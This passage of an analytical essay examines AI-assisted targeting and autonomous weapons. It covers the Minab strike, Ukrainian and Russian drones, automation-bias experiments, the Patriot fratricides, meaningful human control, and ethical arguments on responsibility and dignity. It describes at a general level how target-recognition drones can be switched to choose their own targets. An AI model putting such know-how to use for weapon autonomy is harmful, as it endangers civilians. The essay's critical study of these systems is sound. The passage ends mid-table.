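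The American officials blame the old label and don't mention the reported commander at the site. Both explanations could be true, since a supposed military building is a plausible place to look for a commander. The Pentagon's investigation could resolve this. Central Command received the investigators' report in April, but the Pentagon hadn't released the findings by 26 November 2026. Cohen found that by early July the Pentagon still hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. After an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

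### When a drone loses its pilot

With some loitering munitions, an operator chooses the target from the video. Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon that dates from the last century, detects enemy radar and dives on the source without an operator's approval. Radar is fairly easy to recognise because it transmits a distinctive signal. Recognising a lorry or a person in a camera image is much harder.

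Image recognition is already routine on drones in Ukraine, according to CSIS. The software might draw a box around a vehicle on the pilot's screen. If the pilot selects the vehicle, the software can track it from frame to frame and steer the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds. The pilot has still chosen the target, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. But she can't call off the attack once the link is gone, and the software may lose the vehicle behind trees and start following a different one.

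A small change can be enough to turn a drone that follows a chosen vehicle into one that searches for its own target. If the drone already recognises vehicles and can steer itself into one, it only has to be set to attack whatever it recognises. Any object that scores above the recognition threshold then becomes a target, rather than an entry on a list for an officer to read.

Suppose a drone searches a road with one tank and 200 civilian vehicles. It recognises a tank 90% of the time and mistakes a civilian vehicle for one only 0.5% of the time. If it meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it identifies as a tank, it has a 57% chance of attacking the tank, a 39% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle and a 4% chance of attacking nothing. On a stretch of the front with no civilian traffic, the same drone would be far less dangerous to civilians, although it might attack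 a wreck or a decoy instead of a tank.

### The Kargu-2 and the V2U

The best-known claim that a drone has hunted people by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and other weapons had attacked the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar there the previous year. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and said such systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

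Many news reports took this to mean that a robot had autonomously killed people for the first time. The panel didn't identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that the drones were in autonomous mode when they attacked. STM has since said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. The evidence shows that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel believed it could select targets, but not that it selected any there.

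The evidence for Russia's V2U drone is somewhat better because it comes from captured examples. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined them and reported in June 2025 that the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets, carries a powerful commercial computer, and can navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine does, however, have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons.

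CSIS gives two different assessments of Russia's progress toward full autonomy. It first says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U. It later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It doesn't describe a specific attack to support either statement.

The two statements are partly compatible if they use different standards. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route, its target and how to strike. A drone that flies to an assigned area and attacks the first lorry it recognises would not meet that definition, but it would still be an autonomous weapon because no person chose the lorry. Public evidence shows that Russia has used a drone, the V2U, with the equipment to do this, and Ukrainian intelligence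 says that it does. No published case establishes that a V2U picked a specific victim without human involvement.

Such proof will be hard to get. Investigators may be able to identify a wrecked drone's computer and perhaps its software, but not necessarily whether a pilot selected the target before the link went down. Evidence of how widely such drones are used is also tentative. Activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not rolled out widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

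### Do these tools spare civilians?

Better targeting software could save civilian lives by checking every proposed target against an up-to-date list of schools and hospitals, or by warning an officer that people had just entered a building. A drone that stays on course after jamming is also less likely to hit a nearby house. People make targeting mistakes without AI too. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

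The evidence that existing tools deliver these benefits is weak. CSIS's figure for the benefit of autonomous navigation measures whether a drone hits its target, not whether the target was the right one or who was nearby. Similarly, the number of sites Maven helped strike in Iran measures output, and a faster system with the same error rate will hit more civilian buildings each day.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, is one of the few attempts to check whether using AI in targeting reduces civilian harm. It examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

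A convincing test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, under the same rules about civilian deaths, and investigate who died. Armed forces hold most of the necessary records and seldom publish them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't check can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

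Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. That may be starting to change. In November 2026 Palantir was promoting civilian protection as part of its business, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). In Minab, however, the software already had alerts about old intelligence, and senior commanders could bypass them.

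## Does a human approver catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments that use AI in targeting usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Human approval protects civilians only if that person can spot a bad recommendation and reject it.

An approver can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias can lead an officer to approve a strike on a school because the software labels it a barracks, or to overlook a rocket launcher because the software didn't flag it. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the *Vincennes* did this when, under extreme stress, they rejected their combat system's correct identification of the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner.

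### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

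Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

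In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

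Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds. This probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. Judging by the number of rounds counted, the figure appears to include cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, an error rate no army would knowingly accept in a targeting system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software may therefore make its users less alert to the mistakes that remain.

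*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on a machine. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after warning them that it could be wrong. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

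| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants were university students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble real targeting. Participants also had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. That may explain much of the difference from West Point, where people could see the evidence in the picture.

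Expertise may matter too. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), evidence of automation bias is weaker or absent in studies where experts do tasks like their real work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. An officer approving a strike has far more reason to be careful, but may also be tired, under orders to hurry, and used to software that is nearly always right.

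*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested the influence of advisers in a setting closer to military work. For three months, 62 American cadets did command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths at the expense of civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study didn't test whether cadets catch errors, but it suggests that a robot can sway future officers about as much as a human adviser can.

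### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units operating the Patriot, a highly automated American air-defence system, shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

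The query wasn't an independent check, because the Patriot's computer already used a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that didn't show in the cockpit, so the missing reply misled both the computer and the people supervising it. The computer's other criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have.

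The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

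Commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that units began keeping their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this launched a missile, which homed in on an American F-18 and destroyed it.

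Hawley doesn't say how long that officer had. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the attack after the launch, because it thought there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The person whose order set off the attack hadn't decided to attack anything.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. As in nuclear warning, real attacks were so rare that even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. The board recommended more human oversight and control. It also judged the missile defence a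 substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that distrusted every alarm might have let one through.

Hawley doubts that oversight alone can solve the problem. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and stepping in at the right moment. He also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests.

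### How long a proper review takes

An officer reviewing a list of buildings doesn't face a missile that will arrive in a minute, but a long enough list can create the same pressure. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. The last column gives examples of what might fit into the time:

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed to finish in a day | What a reviewer could check |
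|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | Whether the description fits the picture |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 2 | Also the date of the picture and the no-strike list |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | Also newer images, the origin of the label and signs of civilians nearby |

Some Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong. In Iran, analysts had prepared many of the first 1,000 targets long before the day of the strikes, so not all the reviews had to happen that day. But an old review is useful only if the building hasn't changed since.

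Keeping 14 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 42 people working eight-hour shifts. That is few for a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day, but part of the software's appeal is that it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion that had more than 2,000. Adding 42 reviewers would roughly triple the unit to 62 people, still far fewer than the 2003 cell had.

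The delay is a more serious objection when the target can move. Waiting 20 minutes to bomb a building usually makes little difference, but a rocket launcher could be far away by then. An army could require a long review for fixed targets and allow a shorter one for moving targets, as long as commanders didn't start treating every target as urgent.

More time lets a human approver make more checks, but it doesn't ensure that they will. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites research in which hurried people relied more on a machine and other research in which they relied on it less.

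Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer find errors that the software's summary doesn't reveal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. In 40 cases the description plainly doesn't match the picture, and in the other 60 the software has presented an outdated database entry as current. A reviewer who sees only the summary and its picture can catch at most the first 40, even with a whole day for each target. A second reviewer looking at the same screen can't find the other 60 either. A summary based on the old database entry would have described the school in Minab as part of a naval base. Petrov, by contrast, could ask the operators of a separate warning system what they had detected.

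### Turning "meaningful human control" into measurements

*Meaningful human control* is the contested standard that a person must understand a particular use of force, be able to change it, and answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that pressing a "fire" button when a computer gives a signal, without clearly knowing what is happening, isn't human control in any substantive sense.

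They wrote that paper with Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings; a person who can judge and intervene in time; and someone who is accountable. Article 36 has also called the phrase a placeholder, which is fair because the four elements don't specify how much information or time is enough.

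In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

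The Patriot that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition. Its users wanted to destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the computer responded to a flight path and a missing signal, which weren't enough to distinguish between them. The tracing condition is harder to judge because many people contributed to the shooting, including those who set the criteria, planned the aircraft's route and sent the battery to war before its radios arrived, and none of them intended the result. As stated, neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions requires a person to approve each attack.

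An army could turn much of this into records that an inspector could examine:

| What control needs | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time | How long each target was open before approval, especially in the busiest hour |
| Independent information | Whether the reviewer opened a source that the software hadn't processed, and how old it was |
| Authority to refuse | Whether a refusal stopped the strike, and the name of anyone who overruled it |
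| Recorded refusals | How many targets reviewers refused, why, and whether they were right |

The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. If they refuse 1% of targets, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. An army could find out by planting known errors in exercises. If it planted 50 wrong targets in a practice list of 1,000 and the reviewers refused ten of those 50, they would have caught 20% of the errors. It would also have to count how many sound targets they refused, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

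Such exercises would also give reviewers practice at finding mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes from accidents in air defence, aviation and driving that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see a machine's advice. This may help, but their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

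### Is a person with a machine better than a person alone?

Defenders of AI can fairly argue that an approver using a machine should be compared with a person working alone, not with someone who never errs.

That comparison can favour the machine even if the approver contributes nothing. Suppose officers working alone misjudge 200 out of 1,000 possible targets, and software misjudges 100. Officers who accept every recommendation will make half as many mistakes as before. More active officers might correct 30 of the software's errors but wrongly overturn 50 of its 900 correct judgements, which leaves 120 mistakes, fewer than officers make alone but more than the software makes alone.

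But counting all mistakes equally can be misleading. If the 30 corrections saved homes from bombing and the 50 new mistakes left weapons stores standing, many people would think the officer's review worthwhile. The example also shows that two common claims for military AI, that it reduces errors and that human approval is a real check on it, need separate evidence, because software may reduce errors overall even if human approval is a formality.

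In a laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot's advice reduced participants' accuracy from 72% to roughly 63% across all trials, including those where the robot agreed with them. But the advice was random, so the result shows only how much harm useless advice can do.

The US Air Force came closer to a fair test in 2025, when its DASH 2 experiment compared crews working alone with crews using AI on about 20 problems. In each, the crew had to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. According to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. This describes the software's accuracy, not how often the crews using it chose correctly. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major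 General Robert Claude said that some of the software's options weren't viable, such as an infrared-guided weapon for use in cloudy weather, and concluded that people would have to keep checking them.

In the next experiment, DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans for a battle, and 48% of the plans were viable. The best AI tool was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. He added that the 97% came from the best of several tools, and that its developers had carefully prepared the data for it.

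DASH 3's figures compare software with people, so they don't show whether a person would catch the 3% of plans that weren't viable. Neither experiment tested whether a building was really a barracks. A better test would give the same possible targets, some of them wrong, to officers alone, to software alone and to officers using the software, then count the wrong targets each approved and the sound ones each refused. Air Force researchers have already collected data on the crews' performance in DASH 2, and publishing how often crews accepted a bad recommendation would be a useful start.

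## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it errs less?

If a fair test showed that software approved fewer wrong targets than experienced officers did, some objections to autonomous weapons would lose much of their force and others would lose none. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the ICRC similarly separates objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that would hold however capable the technology became.

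The belief that no machine should choose whom to kill does not depend on how well the weapon works, unlike the fear that it will mistake a farmer for a soldier. Most legal objections do depend on what machines can do, although *Beyond the Ban* describes "techno-pessimists" who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to obey the law of war. The concern that no one could fairly be held responsible for a machine's wrongful killing is harder to classify, because more capable machines might make that problem worse.

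### Recognising a tank and recognising a surrender

Three principles of the law of war matter most here. *Distinction* requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precaution* requires constant care to spare civilians. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if that harm would be excessive.

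All three principles appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but the principles still bind it as customary law, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (Schmitt, 2013). Schmitt headed the international law department at the US Naval War College at the time.

A tank is fairly easy to recognise because sensors can measure its shape, heat and engine noise, and engineers can collect thousands of labelled examples. Surrender is harder to recognise because it depends on what a person intends. A soldier who climbs out of a trench with raised hands may be giving up, waving to a comrade or preparing to throw a grenade, and the law protects him only if he is giving up. It also protects a soldier too badly wounded to fight, even if he is lying on his rifle. In his United Nations *Report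 of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) expected robots to have difficulty with both judgements.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, lists the ICRC's three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be intended to support one side against the other. A shopkeeper who fires a rifle at looters isn't helping either army, so he remains a protected civilian, even though a camera can detect the rifle and the flash. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, predict that somebody will eventually sell a weapon that attacks whoever is firing. Such a weapon could kill the shopkeeper, and they warn that unlawful weapons like it are much easier to build than lawful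 ones.

Judging proportionality requires some calculation. Armies already estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside, and Schmitt thinks a machine could do this about as well. Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the state of the war. In his example, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians. The attack might be lawful early in the war but excessive when the enemy is already close to defeat, because destroying the post would then gain less.

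Schmitt accepted that machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future. He suggested that people could set a limit beforehand, such as the greatest civilian harm acceptable for destroying a lone tank, and let the weapon raise that limit if it found a group of tanks. The limit would have to be very cautious, and commanders would have to change it as the war changed, which is difficult if jamming has cut the weapon's radio link. Today's language models can discuss such trade-offs fluently, which no machine could do in 2013, but Jensen and colleagues found that the same model often gave different answers to the same crisis.

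### The open sea and the city

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought they couldn't meet these rules. Schmitt replied that it had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. In 1991 Iraq could lawfully use its inaccurate Scud missiles against forces in the desert, but firing them towards cities was unlawful.

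The setting matters just as much for an autonomous weapon. Compare one that hunts warships in a remote part of the ocean with one that hunts armed people in a city:

| | Anti-ship weapon in the open sea | Anti-personnel weapon in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Few civilians are present, and warships have recognisable hulls, radars and engine sounds | Fighters may dress as civilians, and civilians may carry guns |
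| Proportionality | Expected civilian deaths are usually close to zero, so there is little to weigh | Expected deaths change whenever someone enters or leaves the street |
| Precaution | The navy can check for shipping first and limit the weapon's range and running time | Someone or something has to keep checking each target until the moment of attack |

Schmitt argues that even a weapon with no ability to recognise civilians could be lawful far from shipping routes, if its limits kept it there. A weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. Anderson and Waxman expected many early autonomous weapons to attack other machines or to operate where civilians are scarce, and thought it a mistake to begin the debate with the hardest setting. Attacks at sea can still require difficult judgements, because a damaged warship may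 try to surrender.

This reasoning answers well the claim that existing law already forbids every autonomous weapon. It is less reassuring about how armies will behave, since they can take a weapon that is lawful in one place and use it in another where it is not. Asaro disputes even the legal point, arguing that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement before every use of lethal force. That would rule out the anti-ship weapon however empty the sea was. The treaty rules that Schmitt quotes contain no such requirement, so Asaro has to infer it from the fact that their drafters were writing for human combatants.

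### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified anyone. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

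1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The more a weapon makes its own choices, the less its programmers can predict or control them. Unless they were negligent, they don't deserve the blame.
3. The commander who sends the weapon doesn't control its choices either, so it would be unfair to blame the commander.
4. The machine can't take the blame, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and only something that can suffer can undergo punishment.
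5. There is no other suitable candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full blame for them. Requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a time, because he expects battle to become too fast for people to stay involved. If a pilot relies on a computer to label aircraft as hostile and the label is wrong, it may also be unfair to blame the pilot.

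The third premise is the easiest to attack. A commander who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk. Schmitt applies the same principle to autonomous weapons, arguing that an operator who releases one where it is likely to do excessive harm has broken the law, whatever target it then selects. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning holds for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he put the weapons of 2007 in that category. His argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own. A drone that attacks anything its software scores above a threshold isn't such a machine, but a weapon controlled by an AI agent that makes and revises its own plans would come closer.

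Even then, a commander may be able to predict the number of wrongful attacks without predicting which ones they will be. If tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 200 attacks, a general who orders 1,000 attacks should expect about five such crimes, and it is fair to hold him responsible for accepting that number. This reply fails if the weapon keeps learning after the tests, or if nobody tested it under realistic conditions, because the general then has no reliable figure to accept. But sending the weapon anyway may be reckless, and he can be held responsible for that too.

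The commander may still not be criminally liable. Heyns points out that commanders are usually liable for a subordinate's crimes only if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. He doubts that many commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough to meet that test. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Volunteering would make it less unfair to punish that person, but it wouldn't make them guilty, and a grieving family might reasonably regard the volunteer as a scapegoat.

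States can be liable without anyone proving that a particular officer was at fault. Heyns proposes relying more on state responsibility, assigning individual responsibility before a weapon is used, and requiring recordings that investigators review after every death. He is less hopeful about lawsuits against manufacturers, because victims would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. A state can admit what happened, pay compensation and withdraw the weapon. Those steps would meet much of the practical need behind Sparrow's first premise, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a particular person must be morally responsible for each death.

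Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that may not exist yet, and against governments that refuse to accept liability. Governments can also avoid answering for strikes that people planned, as the Pentagon's long silence about the school in Minab shows.

### Does a person have to consider each death?

Heyns argues that letting machines decide whom to kill may be inherently wrong, even if they obey the law and save lives on average. He thinks a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He writes that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. His concern covers enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully kill, as well as civilians.

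Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the decision to kill with a court's judgment. Defendants have a right to have people hear and weigh their case, and replacing judges with a program would deprive them of that even if the program were accurate. He thinks the principle of distinction likewise requires more than correctly sorting people into combatants and civilians. Someone has to consider the life at stake, with enough time and information to do it properly, and a machine can't do this if it doesn't understand what a life is.

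The comparison with a court has a weakness, because enemy soldiers get no hearing in war. A sniper may lawfully shoot a soldier who is eating breakfast, and a pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see. If dignity requires careful thought about each person, much of ordinary warfare already violates it.

Like an autonomous weapon, a landmine kills without any understanding of the person who steps on it. Heyns accepts the comparison and says this was one of the reasons for banning landmines. Sparrow also condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody decides who will die. Objecting to both kinds of weapon is at least consistent.

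Bombs are a harder case. A bomb understands nothing either, but the officer who orders an attack on a bridge has thought about the bridge and the people who might be on it. But artillery crews may shell a wood where enemy troops are sheltering without knowing how many there are. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against tanks in an empty desert has thought about the tank crews in roughly the same way. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, saw an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings, but objected that such weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A published reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons don't differ from widely accepted weapons in this way.

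An enraged soldier who shoots a prisoner shows no respect. People blame him because he could have done otherwise, and Heyns values that capacity. Soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law doesn't require, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum may never do more. But the prisoner gains nothing from a capacity that his killer didn't use. The dispute continues. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replied to three scholars who had answered his earlier defence of such weapons, and doubted that they would ever agree.

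Heyns claims only that delegation prevents a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The dignity argument is most persuasive when the machine replaces someone who would have looked at the target and could have held back, such as a guard at a checkpoint or a drone pilot who has watched a man for hours. It has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The anti-ship weapon falls between these cases. It could pass every legal test and still kill 200 sailors without anyone having thought about them, though the same is true of many torpedoes.

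Respecting dignity in this sense could also lead to more deaths. Heyns treats the objection as overriding if it is sound, so it would hold even if machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, in which case people living near the fighting might prefer the machines.

### Arkin's case for lawful robots

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Arkin thinks that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so when it was unsure of a target it could wait, move closer or let an enemy shoot first. It wouldn't act out of fear, anger or revenge. It could carry better sensors and combine information from more sources than a person could in the time available. It also needn't force new evidence to fit its first impression, a mistake Arkin blames for the *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian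 airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also record any abuses they committed, and its presence might discourage such abuses.

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army report on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would turn in a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian.

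Those figures support the claim that people often fall short, but they don't show that a robot would do better. They also cover only some of the ways civilians die. A machine without emotions would still have followed the permissive strike rules Israeli officers described in Gaza, and the outdated database entry behind the strike in Minab didn't result from rage or panic. Removing emotion helps most with crimes soldiers commit against orders, and does much less about bad intelligence or permissive rules.

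Arkin attached strict conditions to his claim. The robots would have to work in narrow, well-defined situations alongside human soldiers, recognise targets better than people do and identify anyone who had surrendered or was too badly hurt to fight. He expected this to happen "not soon and not easily", and in wars between states rather than in the counterinsurgencies of the time. His prototype had run only in simulation. He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, so he and Heyns were closer on policy than in their arguments.

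The wars since 2022 have met some of these conditions but not others. Ukraine and Russia are fighting a war between states, and their drones are expendable, so they don't need to protect themselves. But a small attack drone soon runs out of power, which limits how long it can wait for a clearer view. It usually destroys itself when it strikes, and it can't take prisoners. Both armies have good reason to use autonomy when jamming cuts the radio link, but no soldier can correct the machine then, whereas the robot in Arkin's proposal would have people nearby.

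There is also no public evidence that autonomous weapons have broken the law less often than soldiers in similar fighting. The investigation of American strikes in Somalia found no sign of a similar benefit from targeting software. Arkin may still be right about what engineers could build, but armies have so far put more effort into speed and accuracy than into the restraint his argument depends on.

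### Is there a duty to use the more accurate weapon?

If machines did become more accurate, refusing to use them could be wrong. The principle of precaution already requires an attacker to choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm. Heyns acknowledges that this might create an obligation to use robots if they could obey the law better than people. Arkin suggests a moral imperative to use them, and points out that Human Rights Watch had said much the same about using precision-guided bombs in cities. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, Anderson and Waxman write that it would be morally wrong not to seek whatever reductions in harm such technologies can offer.

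Asaro replies that precision makes more ethical conduct possible but doesn't guarantee it. A precise weapon can still kill the wrong person if someone chooses the wrong target. He adds that if software recognises targets better than people do, it could advise them instead of replacing them. That would leave the decision with a human and perhaps keep most of the improvement in accuracy.

Suppose a commander has three ways to attack an ammunition store in a town, all equally likely to destroy it:

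| Method | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Soldiers with mortars | 10 |
| Autonomous weapon | 4 |
| The same weapon, with an officer approving its target | 5 |

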